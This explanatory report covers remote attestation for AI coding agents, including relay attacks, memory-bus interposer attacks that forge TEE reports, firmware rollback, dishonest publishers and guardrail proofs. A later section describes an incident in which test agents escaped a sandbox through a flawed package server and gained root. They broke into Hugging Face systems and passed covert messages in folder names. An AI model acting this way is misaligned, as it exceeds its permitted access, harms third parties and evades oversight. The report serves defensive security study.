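|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | The VM's | Yes |
| Load balancer that forwards TCP connections unopened | The VM's | Yes |
| Gateway that ends the TLS connection | The gateway's | No |
| The same gateway, with an inner encrypted channel | The gateway's outside, the VM's inside | Yes, for the inner key |

Spina and colleagues recommend the load balancer that leaves TLS intact. It can't route by web address or inspect requests, but many AI services don't need those features. It may also send each new connection to a different VM, so the customer has to check the evidence for each one.

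If the gateway has to stay, the customer and the VM can agree on a second key inside the gateway's connection. The VM's evidence commits to this inner key, and the customer encrypts the source code's decryption key with it. The gateway can then read only ciphertext, so it can no longer inspect what the customer sends, but it can still delay or drop messages and observe their size and timing. Such channels are in production use but not yet standardized.

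An operator could attest the gateway instead and have the gateway check the VM. The customer would then depend on the gateway to handle the decrypted data correctly and to connect only to approved VMs.

### Resumed sessions

After a full handshake, a TLS server can give the client a ticket to resume the session, which makes the next connection faster. In a resumed connection the server normally sends no certificate, so the client has no public key to compare with the attestation report and relies on the evidence it checked earlier. TLS 1.3 allows tickets to last up to seven days, far longer than the MITRE draft's reporting interval.

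A resumed connection can use a new Diffie–Hellman exchange, which gives it new encryption keys but does not renew the evidence. Spina and colleagues suggest turning tickets off, limiting their lifetime to the reporting interval, or making the client check the VM's current status before it sends data.

TLS 1.3 also lets a returning client send data in its first message, before the server has replied. An attacker can record that message and send it again. If several VMs share the keys that protect their tickets, a VM the customer never checked may accept the data. The MITRE draft therefore requires servers to turn this feature off or to reject such data and perform a full handshake. The ProVerif models do not cover resumed sessions, so these risks are separate from the seven results.

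### CPU and GPU reports

The coding agent calls a remote model, but an operator could instead run an open-weight model on a GPU in the agent's server. The CPU and the GPU would then each sign a report, with keys from different manufacturers. A dishonest operator could combine a valid report from the server's CPU with a report from an approved GPU elsewhere, while running the model on a GPU whose memory the host can read.

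The MITRE draft requires the verifier to be able to derive the GPU's nonce from the inputs to the CPU's nonce. For example:

GPU nonce = H("GPU" || H(TLS public key) || verifier's challenge)

The verifier recalculates this value and rejects a GPU report from another session. A server with eight GPUs has to supply eight reports, and if any one of them fails, the whole server fails verification.

Spina and colleagues present the shared nonce as a defence against replaying reports between devices. The shared nonce does not show that the GPU is attached to this CPU, because the host could forward it to a GPU in another machine, just as B forwarded the customer's nonce to A. To rule that out, measured software in the VM also has to open an encrypted connection to the GPU that signed the report and send the model's data only over that connection.

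### Tasks that run on another machine

Even a perfect binding covers only the connection between the customer and the attested VM. Suppose the customer's connection ends at machine A, which has the approved firewall rules. The program on A puts each task in a queue, and machine B, which has unrestricted internet access, collects the tasks and runs the agent. The evidence about A's network policy is true, but that policy doesn't apply to the agent on B.

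The four firewall rules would not prevent this. They restrict new outbound connections, but B opens the connection to A, and the second rule lets A reply. This design does not require bad intentions. Many systems separate the program that receives tasks from the machines that run them, and a scheduler may move work when a server fails. If a gateway keeps the customer's connection open during the move, the customer may not notice.

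The customer has to check A's code to see whether A sends work to other machines. If it does, A should require evidence from each worker before sending it a task, and check that the evidence is bound to its connection with that worker. A's measured configuration should contain the approved hashes for each worker, including those of the worker's firewall rules. The customer can then verify A directly and rely on A's reviewed code to verify B. The guards in Grimlock check each other's evidence in a similar way.

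A should also withhold the source code's decryption key until the worker has passed. The MITRE draft relies on this step when a scheduler moves a workload to a machine without a TEE. Because the new machine cannot produce valid hardware evidence, it never receives the key. If the new machine has a TEE but looser firewall rules, its hardware evidence will be valid, so A must also compare the rules.

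In one of Mihalcea's use cases, an AI agent has to supply fresh evidence over its existing connection before a payment or a privileged command. The evidence should cover the agent's current permissions and policy configuration. For the coding agent, it should come from the machine about to run the command, which may not be the one that received the task.

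## Who must be trusted, and how evidence has been forged

Fresh evidence from the right machine can still be false. The chip maker could have lost control of a key, the measuring program could report the hash of a file it never read, and the author of the reference values could have approved a bad configuration. The table lists what the coding agent's customer must assume, starting with the hardware.

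| Party or component | What the customer assumes | What happens if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | It certifies only signing keys inside genuine chips, and those keys stay secret | Anyone with a certified key can sign any report on any computer |
| Processor's firmware | It computes the launch measurement correctly and keeps the host out of the VM's memory | The host can change the VM after the measurement, or obtain a report with false hashes |
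| Cloud provider, which holds the machine | Nobody attaches hardware to the memory or the processor | An intruder can read the VM's secrets and, on some processors, the signing key |
| Verification service | It carries out every check, including the nonce | Old or forged evidence receives a valid approval |
| VM's kernel | It returns the firewall rules that it enforces | The measuring program hashes a harmless listing |
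| Measuring program | It reads the real rules and records their real hash | The register and the log agree with each other but not with the VM |
| Publisher of results | It passes on failures as well as successes | The customer keeps trusting a machine that has failed |
| Author of the reference values | The author read and understood what the hashes stand for | Every hash matches, and the agent can still connect anywhere |

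The customer can check some of these assumptions using the evidence itself. For instance, the launch measurement identifies the kernel and the measuring program that the VM started with. But the customer cannot use a report to check whether the chip that signed it is trustworthy.

### Three kinds of trust anchor

A report reaches the customer through a chain of certificates or as a signed token, and other companies may run services along the way. Spina and colleagues sort these paths into three types in the MITRE draft.

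| Type | Path from the chip to the customer | Whom the customer trusts |
|---|---|---|
| A: silicon-rooted | Certificates lead straight to the chip maker's public root | The chip maker, as a manufacturer |
| B: provider-mediated | The path includes a cloud provider's credential or verification service | The chip maker and the cloud provider |
| C: vendor-service-mediated | An online service run by the chip maker issues the token or certificate | The chip maker, as a manufacturer and as the operator of a service |

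With type A, the customer could use its own laptop to check the coding agent's report. With type B, the customer would receive a token in which the cloud provider states that the report is valid. A dishonest provider could issue that token for a machine without a TEE.

The draft expects different relying parties to accept different types. A cloud provider, or a tenant that already relies on its provider, can accept all three. An operator with regulated customers may accept some services and exclude others. End users, including the coding agent's customer, normally accept only type A because they didn't choose the cloud provider.

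One machine can produce several types of evidence. If the operator ran a model on a local GPU, the VM's report might be type A and the GPU's token might be type C. A customer with a strict policy would then reject the deployment even if both devices were sound. The draft therefore requires operators to disclose the type for each piece of evidence.

Spina and colleagues call the strict policy "Provider-Independent", which overstates the customer's independence. A customer who accepts only type A removes the cloud provider from the chain of certificates, but the machine is still in the provider's building, and the same draft relies on the provider's security staff to guard against physical attacks.

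### Attacks on the memory bus

The processor encrypts a confidential VM's data before sending it to the memory modules. In 2025 researchers published three attacks that place an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot.

All three attacks work because the encryption always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address. In WireTap and TEE.fail, the attacker uses the interposer to observe traffic and learns secrets by recognising repeated ciphertexts. In Battering RAM, the interposer redirects memory addresses so that the attacker can reach protected data.

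| Attack | Affected systems | Equipment cost | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | The key that signs SGX attestation reports |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Under $50 | Access to protected memory, which on SGX can expose attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5; all with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | On Intel, a key for forging SGX and TDX reports; on AMD, secrets from inside a confidential VM |

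SGX, Intel's older kind of TEE, protects single programs. WireTap's equipment is built from second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and Keysight (2025) describes the forged reports it produces as indistinguishable from genuine ones. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says Battering RAM's interposer costs less than 50 euros.

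TEE.fail matters most for current deployments because it works on newer servers and against TDX. Chuang, Seto and colleagues note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000. They built theirs with tweezers and simple soldering irons, then extracted a key from an Intel machine. Checking for missing security updates would not have helped, because the machine's status was "UpToDate", which meant that Intel considered it fully trusted.

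With that key, an attacker can sign a TDX report on any computer, even one without a TEE or a firewall. The report can contain any values, including the approved launch measurement and the register value for the coding agent's four firewall rules. If the customer accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor, its security depends on the physical protection of every such processor, because an attacker needs the key from only one.

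Chuang and colleagues used forged reports against dstack, the system that records its deployment file in a TDX register. They could also present another computer's GPU evidence as their own. Two dstack applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection.

The result on AMD was more limited. *TEE Anchor* explains that Intel's signing keys pass through main memory, where an interposer can observe their use. On AMD, Chuang and colleagues instead extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, an encryption library, running inside a confidential VM. They did not forge an AMD report, but an attacker who obtained the VM's TLS key could impersonate the VM in a relay attack, which is nearly as bad for the customer.

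The underlying weakness will probably remain for years. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot change the memory encryption on existing processors with an update. Intel's earlier processors for personal computers had stronger encryption, but it protected at most 512 MB of memory, and servers need up to a terabyte.

### Whether physical attacks are out of scope

In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced no plans for mitigations because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model. Intel (2025) responded similarly to WireTap and Battering RAM, citing a paper it had published in 2021. It did not plan to issue a vulnerability number, but it recommended an optional memory-integrity mode on newer Xeons as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position in its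 *TEE.fail* (2025).

The security expert Bruce Schneier disagrees. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), he accepts that the attacks need physical access but calls this "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

The makers stated this limit before the attacks appeared, so their reply is consistent. Whether it reassures customers depends on who has access to the machine. If the coding agent really runs in a large public cloud, the operator can't open the server. An attacker would need help from the provider's staff, and many customers will reasonably accept that risk.

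If the operator being checked owns the machine, they have unlimited, unsupervised physical access to it. A valid TDX report then shows little more than that the operator either runs the approved software or has spent up to $1,000 to avoid running it. The report is more useful against people without physical access, since it can expose a remote intruder or an employee who has administrator rights but cannot enter the server room.

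An operator's claim to rent a machine from a public cloud doesn't rule out forgery either, because the operator could be forging reports with a key from a server it owns. Intel advises relying parties to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust. To follow this advice, the customer needs evidence of who physically holds the machine, which an ordinary report doesn't contain.

#### Evidence of who holds the machine

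*TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation issue a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it manages. The customer's verifier checks the attestation report as usual, then compares the processor's identifier with the one in the certificate. This extra check took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel's TEEs. A stolen signing key doesn't defeat the check, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the processor it came from.

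The certificate's value to the customer depends on who signed it. For the coding agent, a cloud provider's signature would be useful, but the operator's own would only confirm that the machine is held by the party the customer is trying to check. The same objection applies to Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which an owner certifies its own machines.

AMD offers registered cloud providers a signing key, called a VLEK, that ties a report to a particular provider. The Proof of Cloud Alliance may be more suitable for an operator with its own servers. Several organisations jointly maintain a public registry of processors and their locations, and can send someone to inspect a machine before voting to add it. This customer needs people other than the owner to be involved, although their involvement makes the procedure costly, which *TEE Anchor* criticises. The owner could still install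 an interposer after an inspection, so the building's management has to keep the owner away from the hardware.

### Firmware rollback and minimum versions

Software attacks don't require anyone to open the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) lists several recent ones against SEV-SNP, including Fabricked and StackWarp, both from 2026. At startup, Fabricked changes how the processor routes data, which bypasses the hardware's protections. StackWarp exploits a fault in how processor cores share a component, and lets an attacker corrupt data or redirect programs inside a VM. AMD has issued updates for both.

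An update helps only if the customer can tell that the machine has installed it. A host administrator may be able to reinstall the old firmware and exploit its flaw, which is called a rollback attack. The attestation report includes the firmware's version, and the verifier rejects any version below a minimum. The MITRE draft requires such a minimum for the processor's bootloader, TEE firmware and microcode (the processor's own updatable instructions).

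This check is useless if vulnerable firmware can report a false version. In AMD's first confidential VMs, each chip had one permanent signing key, and the version was only a field in the report. An attacker could install old firmware, extract the key, and sign reports with any version number.

SEV-SNP prevents this by giving each version its own key. Simplified to one layer of firmware, the chip starts with a root secret and hashes it repeatedly:

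s₂₅₅ = root secret

sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

Version 10 of the firmware receives s₁₀ and derives its signing key from it. It can hash s₁₀ to get s₉, but to get s₁₁ it would have to reverse the hash function. AMD issues a separate certificate for each chip and version, so a signature made with version 10's key cannot pass as version 11's. An attacker who controls the old firmware therefore cannot claim a newer version, and the minimum-version check rejects the report.

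#### The case of EPYC Milan

Shen and Qin defeated this design on EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. Their attack combines two flaws.

The first flaw lets someone who controls the host run their own code on the chip's security processor. AMD disclosed it in 2021 and raised the version number with the fix. Milan's permanent startup code still accepts the old firmware, so an attacker can always go back to it. However, they receive only the old version's key, so the minimum-version check still works at this point.

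The second flaw let Shen and Qin recover the whole root secret. AMD had blocked software from reading the secret after startup but had not blocked changes to the place where the chip stores it. Anyone who has the secret can calculate the key for every version, including versions that AMD has not yet released, and can then choose the version number that the minimum-version check reads.

The attack requires full control of the host's software and the ability to replace its firmware. Server owners normally have both, but an operator who only rents a VM does not. Each chip has its own secret, but one chip's secret is enough for an operator to forge reports about its own machine.

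AMD replied in April 2026 that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. That reasoning is unconvincing because the owner of a Milan machine can reintroduce the flaw at any time. A cautious customer should reject reports from Milan processors unless it trusts whoever controls the host. Shen and Qin tested the full attack only on Milan, and AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 designs have an extra check that blocks the first flaw.

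### Software that measures itself

A program cannot prove that it is unmodified by reporting its own hash. Let P be the approved measuring program and P′ a version that the operator has altered. The verifier sends a nonce n and expects the reply H(n || P). P′ can keep a copy of P on disk, compute the expected hash from it and return that. The nonce prevents P′ from replaying an old reply, but it doesn't show which program is running.

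Measured boot avoids this, because it would record the hash of P′ in the register before P′ could run. But the hash only covers the program as the VM loaded it. An attacker who later takes over the kernel can alter the program in memory, or make the kernel return the approved listing whenever the program reads the firewall rules. The hardware will still sign the evidence about the rules, even though it now comes from a compromised system.

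A malicious host can compromise a VM's kernel from the start without changing the launch measurement. Shen and Qin describe work by Takekoshi and colleagues on the tables that a host uses to describe virtual hardware to a VM. These tables can contain code, but the launch measurement leaves them out, so the host could use them to run its own code in the kernel.

### Tying action records to the platform

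Records of what an agent did have the same problem. The coding agent's software might write and sign a record that the agent installed a package from the mirror on the customer's instructions. The signature shows which key signed the record, but the operator's software holds that key and wrote every field.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, describes the problem as "the witness is also the suspect". Sokolov compares the agent's record to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes, and hardware evidence to a sealed flight recorder. The proposal is to combine them:

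1. The agent's software writes a record of the action, the authority for it and the outcome.
2. It hashes the outcome and passes the hash to the TPM together with the verifier's nonce.
3. The TPM signs both along with its measurement registers.
4. The verifier checks the quote against its reference values, and separately checks whether the agent had permission for the action.

The result is two verdicts, one on the action and one on the platform. The action is authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate, and the platform is attested, contested (its measurements are wrong) or expired (its evidence is too old). The most interesting combination is an authorised action on a contested platform, where the record looks proper but the machine was not running the approved software.

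Sokolov tested the idea with an emulated TPM and an invented action record. The verifier accepted the correct state, marked the platform as contested after the value representing the model changed, marked a replayed quote as expired, and rejected a substituted outcome. These results show that the binding works as designed, but they provide little evidence about a real deployment because Sokolov ran each case only once, with a stand-in for the model.

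The TPM is less independent than a flight recorder, which has its own connections to the aircraft's instruments. The TPM receives its data from the software being checked. If the agent sends the source code to an unknown server but records a harmless package download, the TPM will sign the hash of the false record. The approved measurements make this less likely, provided that somebody has reviewed the recording software and nobody has compromised it since.

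Sokolov (2026) writes in *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, an Internet-Draft from August, that this combination "does not dissolve trust assumptions; it relocates them".

An auditor also cannot settle the matter by running the model again. Most agents' output is partly random, so a second run may give a different answer. Sokolov notes that even with the same random numbers, parallel processors can add numbers in a different order and get slightly different results.

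#### A verifier that did not check the nonce

For the Internet-Draft, Sokolov also sent evidence from an emulated TPM to Veraison, an open-source verifier. Veraison approved the correct state and rejected both a changed register and an altered quote. But Veraison's sample code for TPM evidence never compared the nonce in the quote with the one it had sent, so it could have approved an old quote with a valid signature and matching registers.

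This was example code, not a production service, but it shows how a verification service can fail without any dishonesty. The signature on its approval would be valid, and the customer would see nothing wrong. A customer can test for this fault by submitting an old quote and checking whether the service rejects it.

Another limitation for agents is that the experiment compared a register containing the outcome's hash with a reference value, so the verifier had to know the correct outcome in advance. Nobody can know that for the coding agent's output. For such an agent, the hash should go alongside the nonce in the data that the TPM signs, as in Sokolov's first experiment, so that it doesn't affect the registers.

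### Measuring from a higher privilege level or from outside

If an attacker controls the kernel, the measuring program must run where the kernel cannot change it. AMD's confidential VMs have four privilege levels, numbered from 0, the most powerful, to 3. Spina and colleagues allow the software that evaluates the evidence to run at level 0 while the ordinary kernel runs at level 2 or 3. If the measuring program also runs at level 0, it can read the kernel's memory, but the kernel cannot change the program.

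The report also includes a privilege level, and software at level 2 cannot obtain a report marked with level 0. The customer can therefore tell whether the protected program or the kernel requested the report, as long as the customer's verifier checks this field. The customer also needs a reference value for the protected program, which is now part of the trusted computing base.

This arrangement makes the measurement harder to falsify but also harder to take. A program inside the kernel's environment can get the firewall rules in readable form. A program at level 0 has to find them in raw memory, whose layout can change with each kernel version. A hostile kernel could also leave the approved rules in memory and handle packets without applying them, so the program has to check the kernel's code as well as its data.

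Measurements taken from outside a machine do not depend on its kernel. The host of an ordinary VM can take them by inspecting the VM's memory. A TEE prevents this inspection to keep the cloud provider from reading the source code, so the provider cannot check the firewall either. An outside observer can see only what leaves the protected VM, for example with a network tap.

Auditors could also compare the agent's records with those of the services it used. Sokolov expects them to do this and gives a payment instruction as an example. For the coding agent, the model provider's request log would be useful because the operator doesn't control it. The package mirror's log would be much less useful, since the operator could edit it along with the agent's own records. Neither log would show a connection to any other server.

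### The program that judges the evidence and the publisher

In the MITRE draft, a program called the appraiser judges the measurements, and the customer normally sees only its signed verdict. Spina and colleagues give good reasons for this: the raw data can reveal how the workload operates, and checking a kernel may involve gigabytes of memory.

But the customer then has to trust the appraiser's settings. Somebody could turn off the firewall check, and the appraiser would still sign "passed". The draft recommends including a hash of the appraiser's policy in the evidence, which helps if the customer can obtain and read the policy. But by default, end users see only an overall status, without container digests or the results of individual kernel checks. That is too little for a customer who wants to know where the coding agent can connect.

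The verdict then goes through the publisher, which may have been compromised or may belong to an operator that would prefer to hide a failure. A dishonest publisher would do better to keep reporting success than to stop sending verdicts, because the customer stops trusting a machine when its verdicts stop arriving, so silence gains little time.

Spina and colleagues correctly argue that the publisher can't forge evidence because it doesn't have the TEE's signing keys. But in the draft's protocol the publisher signs each message, including the words "passed" or "failed", so a customer who checks only that signature would accept a false "passed". The customer also has to check the appraiser's signature on the verdict inside the message.

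The draft's remaining defence is a public log of verdicts that nobody can quietly edit, like the transparency logs for software releases. Imagine that the appraiser finds an unapproved firewall rule and issues verdict 203, "failed". The publisher could respond in several ways:

| What the publisher does with verdict 203 | What the customer finds in the log |
|---|---|
| Sends the customer a false "passed" | The appraiser's signed "failed" with the same number |
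| Sends nothing about 203 and continues with 204 | A "failed" verdict that the customer never received |
| Sends a false "passed" and keeps the real verdict out of the log | No verdict 203 |

The draft's claim that any discrepancy proves the publisher lied is fair when the log contains a signed "failed" and the customer holds a "passed" with the same number. A missing entry is weaker evidence, because the network could have lost it.

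The log also has to receive verdicts by a route that the publisher doesn't control. If the publisher is the only connection to the outside, it can withhold a failure from both the log and the customer. Even a separate connection may not help, since the host can block that too. The customer can refuse any "passed" verdict that lacks the appraiser's signature or proof that the log contains it. A publisher that hides a failure then has no valid approval to show instead.

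At one verdict a minute, each machine would add 525,600 entries a year, and the public could see every failure. Operators may object to both, and could instead publish one hash an hour that covers 60 verdicts and show the individual verdicts only to customers. This would reduce public entries to 8,760 a year. But customers would wait up to an hour for proof that a verdict is in the log, and a dishonest publisher could use that hour to obtain another decryption key.

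## What matching hashes say about what an agent can do

If every hash in the coding agent's evidence is genuine, fresh and from the right machine, the customer knows which firewall rules and allowlist the VM has loaded, but not yet what the agent can do under them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test sandbox even though its outbound network controls were still blocking direct connections to the internet.

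### The way out through a permitted service

The sandbox described in OpenAI's technical report on the incident resembles the coding agent's sandbox in the running example. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The agents had no direct internet access. They installed software through JFrog's package server, Artifactory, which OpenAI ran inside its research environment. Artifactory had the same role as the example's package mirror.

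On 8 July agents used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the public internet. On 9 July two agents separately gained root access (full administrator rights) to the parent virtual machine of their sandbox. One of them tried to connect to the internet directly, but the outbound controls blocked it, and it then connected through Artifactory. The agents were looking for solutions to their test and guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of its production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

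OpenAI's report does not mention any attestation of this environment, so the table describes what hashes would have shown rather than the results of an actual check.

| Item that a verifier could have checked | Would its hash have changed? |
|---|---|
| Launch measurement of the parent VM | No, because the agents gained root access after it started |
| Sandbox's container image | No, because the agents worked inside the running container |
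| Outbound firewall rules | Apparently not, since they still refused direct connections |
| Allowlist that included Artifactory | No, because Artifactory was a permitted destination |
| Artifactory's program files | Not on 8 July, because the flaw was in the installed version |
| Artifactory's plugins and user accounts | Yes, in an earlier break-in that began in June |
| A container image that agents replaced in Artifactory | Yes |

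The last two rows show where hashes would have helped. In June, agents exploited a different flaw to take control of Artifactory, then added administrator accounts and plugins. Regularly hashing those settings could have exposed the change days before OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July. After OpenAI rebuilt the server, agents made it store their own container image under a trusted image's name. A machine that requested the trusted image by digest would have rejected the substitute. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the substitute.

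The flaw in Artifactory and the root access undermine the evidence in different ways. Agents reached the internet a day before the root access that OpenAI describes, so the escape did not depend on root access. Even a tamper-proof measuring program would have correctly reported that the approved rules were in place throughout.

An agent with root access to the parent VM could have made measuring programs there report any result. The outbound controls stopped an agent that already had this access, which suggests that they ran outside the VM. Measurements taken outside the VM would have stayed reliable, and their hashes would still have matched the expected values.

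OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this environment and now prohibits high-risk workloads from having "direct or transitive" internet access, where transitive means through another system.

### Reach beyond the allowlist

A hash shows which policy is loaded. What the policy permits in effect also depends on the services it lets the agent contact. Let D be the set of destinations on the allowlist, and let F(X) be all the systems that the members of a set X can contact on the agent's behalf, whether through a normal feature or a flaw. The agent's real reach is

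R = D ∪ F(D) ∪ F(F(D)) ∪ …

For the coding agent, D contains the model provider and the package mirror. If the mirror downloads missing packages from a public registry, R contains that registry too. If the mirror has a flaw like Artifactory's, R may contain the whole internet. The hash of the allowlist covers only D, so it does not change when someone updates the mirror or discovers the flaw.

Agents can also misuse a permitted service without exploiting any flaw. From May, agents working on separate tasks at OpenAI used the Artifactory login they had been given to leave each other notes on the server. After OpenAI rebuilt the server and restricted their access, agents started putting messages in folder names. In both cases, every connection went to an approved destination.

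Spina and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the MITRE draft. Their sensor for outbound connections records which process connected where, but not what it sent, so it cannot detect data hidden in DNS lookups, ordinary API requests or the timing of packets. They suggest that operators with sensitive data also inspect the names in DNS queries or measure how random the transmitted data looks. The randomness test helps little with encrypted or compressed traffic, which always looks random.

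The coding agent has a more basic problem, because its job includes sending source code to the model provider. The allowlist names a service but not an account on that service. If hidden instructions in a document made the agent use an attacker's account with the same provider, the host name, the certificate and every hash would stay the same. The operator could have the egress proxy replace the credentials in each request with the operator's, but the proxy would have to decrypt the traffic, so the customer would have to trust it with the source code too.

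### From hashes to properties

*Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) argues that a relying party wants to know whether a program obeys a security policy, but a matching hash shows only which program is running. Any conclusion about the program's behaviour is then "based purely on trust, not on verification". The paper also notes that frequent patches make lists of approved hashes unmanageable.

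Haldar and colleagues use a language virtual machine, such as the one that runs Java programs. Unlike a confidential VM, it runs a single program in a portable format. The virtual machine checks the program's properties for the remote party and reports the result. For example, it could confirm that a program uses only a restricted interface that rules out arbitrary network connections. It can also monitor the program as it runs, or run analysis code that the remote party sends. They built a prototype with two applications, a peer-to-peer network and a distributed computing service.

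The remote party still identifies the virtual machine by its hash, but one reference value for the checker can replace a long list of values for the programs it checks.

The method suits the coding agent poorly because it requires portable code that preserves type and class information, while the agent runs shell commands and compiled tools. Also, no checker can, even in theory, decide for every program whether it will ever contact a given address. A checker must therefore reject some harmless programs, miss some harmful ones, or enforce the rule while the program runs.

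Firewall rules are much easier to analyse than programs, so sending analysis code is attractive here. If an operator does not want to show its rules to customers, a customer could send a small checking program, which measured software in the VM would run on the loaded rules. The evidence would contain the checker's hash and output, but not the rules.

Sadeghi and Stüble took another approach in the same year in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*. As Bechtold (2005) explains in *Property-based Remote Attestation*, their mechanisms translate between the properties a relying party demands and the configurations that have them. Typically, a trusted third party examines a configuration and certifies that it has a property. The machine can then prove the property without revealing its configuration, which also prevents relying parties from discriminating against a particular vendor's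 software.

For the coding agent, an auditor could certify that a given hash belongs to firewall rules that permit only two destinations. The customer would no longer have to read the rules, but would depend on the auditor having read them correctly and having certified the property that matters. For example, an auditor could have truthfully certified that OpenAI's sandbox had no direct internet access. The property that would have mattered is that no permitted service provided a path to the internet, which is much harder to establish.

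### Calculating which destinations are reachable

An analysis program can work out which destinations a network configuration permits. It treats each firewall rule as a set of packets, described by address, port, protocol and connection state, and combines these sets in the order in which the firewall applies the rules. For the coding agent, it would ask:

Can any packet that starts a new connection pass the rules and leave the VM for a destination other than port 443 at 203.0.113.10 or 198.51.100.20?

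The rules allow no new outbound connections to unapproved destinations, because the only two rules that accept new outbound connections each match a single approved destination. The analysis covers every possible packet because it works with whole ranges of addresses. Testing destinations one by one would be impractical, since 2^32 IPv4 addresses, 2^16 ports and two protocols give about 5.6 × 10^14 combinations, which would take about 18 years to test at a million per second.

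The same method works for a whole network if the program also has the rules of the cloud firewall, the routers and the other machines, because it can then follow a packet from one device to the next. It is harder to decide how the program should treat servers such as a package mirror, which might pass requests on. If it treats each connection as ending at the server, it would report that OpenAI's sandbox could not reach the internet. It would find the path from the sandbox through Artifactory to the internet if it treated every server as a possible relay.

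The cautious assumption produces a warning for every mirror that downloads packages on demand. An operator could remove the path by giving the mirror no outbound access and having a separate machine download approved packages and copy them to the mirror. Agents would then have to wait for any package not yet copied.

The analysis is also worth running a second time without the rules inside the coding agent's VM, since an agent with root access could delete them. If the cloud firewall permits all outbound traffic, the result changes from two reachable destinations to the whole internet. Comparing the two results would show the customer how much of the policy depends on the agent staying in its sandbox.

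These calculations require little computation for a small deployment, but collecting the inputs takes considerable effort. The customer needs the full text of every relevant configuration, with hashes or signed statements that tie each one to the device in use. The result is also accurate only as long as the devices apply the loaded rules correctly.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

A guardrail is a program that screens an agent's inputs, actions or answers. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, designed a way to show that a particular guardrail was applied to a particular answer, while the developer keeps the agent private:

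1. The developer starts a public wrapper program, which includes the guardrail, in an AWS Nitro Enclave. The enclave's launch measurement covers both.
2. The wrapper loads the private agent, which the measurement does not cover, and passes its inputs and outputs through the guardrail.
3. For each answer, the wrapper obtains a signed document containing the measurement and H(question, answer).
4. The user builds the public program to get the expected measurement, then checks both values and the signature.

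In tests, the checks exposed all 210 altered guardrails, documents and answers, as fixed comparisons should. The measurements of delay are more informative:

| Step | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Answers in the safety test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Fact check with Loki | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Answers in the factual test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

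Producing the signed document took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. Jin and colleagues put the average overhead at 34%, but this figure is rough because response times varied so much. The enclave also needed a larger server, which cost 19.2 cents an hour instead of about one cent.

The guardrails themselves made many mistakes. Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe examples, so nearly half would have passed with a valid proof attached. Its warnings were correct 59% of the time. Loki caught 81% of the non-factual examples, and 71% of its warnings were correct.

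Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising the proof as a proof of safety. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can test against it in private until harmful answers pass. They recommend that users ask for a guardrail that the research community considers best practice, which helps with accuracy but doesn't prevent this private testing.

In the experiments, Llama Guard ran on an outside service, so the enclave's measurement covered the code that called the model but not the model that made the judgement. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

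They also point out that a flaw in the wrapper could let the private agent run commands in the enclave and bypass the guardrail. To prevent this, they propose restricting the private part to text, such as prompts. The coding agent has to run code, so the operator would need to put its shell in a separate sandbox and have the wrapper check each command before it reaches the sandbox.

### Attesting what the agent does

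AEGIS, the system presented in *Attestation is All You Need*, checks an agent's actions instead of its files. It is designed for shared scientific computing clusters, where an agent may have valid credentials but follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a data file. Each agent gets a signed profile of permitted behaviour, tied to its job on the cluster. The profile specifies which files the agent may read, how much data it may send and where, which tools it may run, and whether it may share data with other agents.

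An eBPF program on each machine monitors six system calls, including those that open files, make connections and start programs. Once a second, a collector signs a record of these actions and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent, withdraw its access to shared files, suspend the job or end it. The verifier also compares agents with each other, which can reveal that two are passing data when one writes to a file and the other reads it soon afterwards.

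The researchers tested four attacks: instructions hidden in a shared file, instructions left by another user's job on the same machine, a compromised tool, and two agents working together. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials. The median detection delay was 0.5 seconds, because the attacks began halfway through a one-second interval. By then the agents had sent between 50 and 519 bytes, depending on the attack, which is enough to hold a 32-byte encryption key.

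The overhead depends on what the agent does. The verifier used less than 0.055% of the machine's processing capacity in these trials. Programs that only opened files ran 24% slower, and programs that only read them ran 28% slower. In simulations of a mixed workload, the total overhead rose from 1.1% with 10 agents to 4% with 500.

In a simulated comparison, three simpler defences each detected two of the four attacks, and a system that analysed each agent separately detected none. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers designed both the attacks and the rules that detected them. Detection also relied on four specialised checks, and removing any one of them left one attack undetected. One of the checks, a search for known attack phrases, is off by default.

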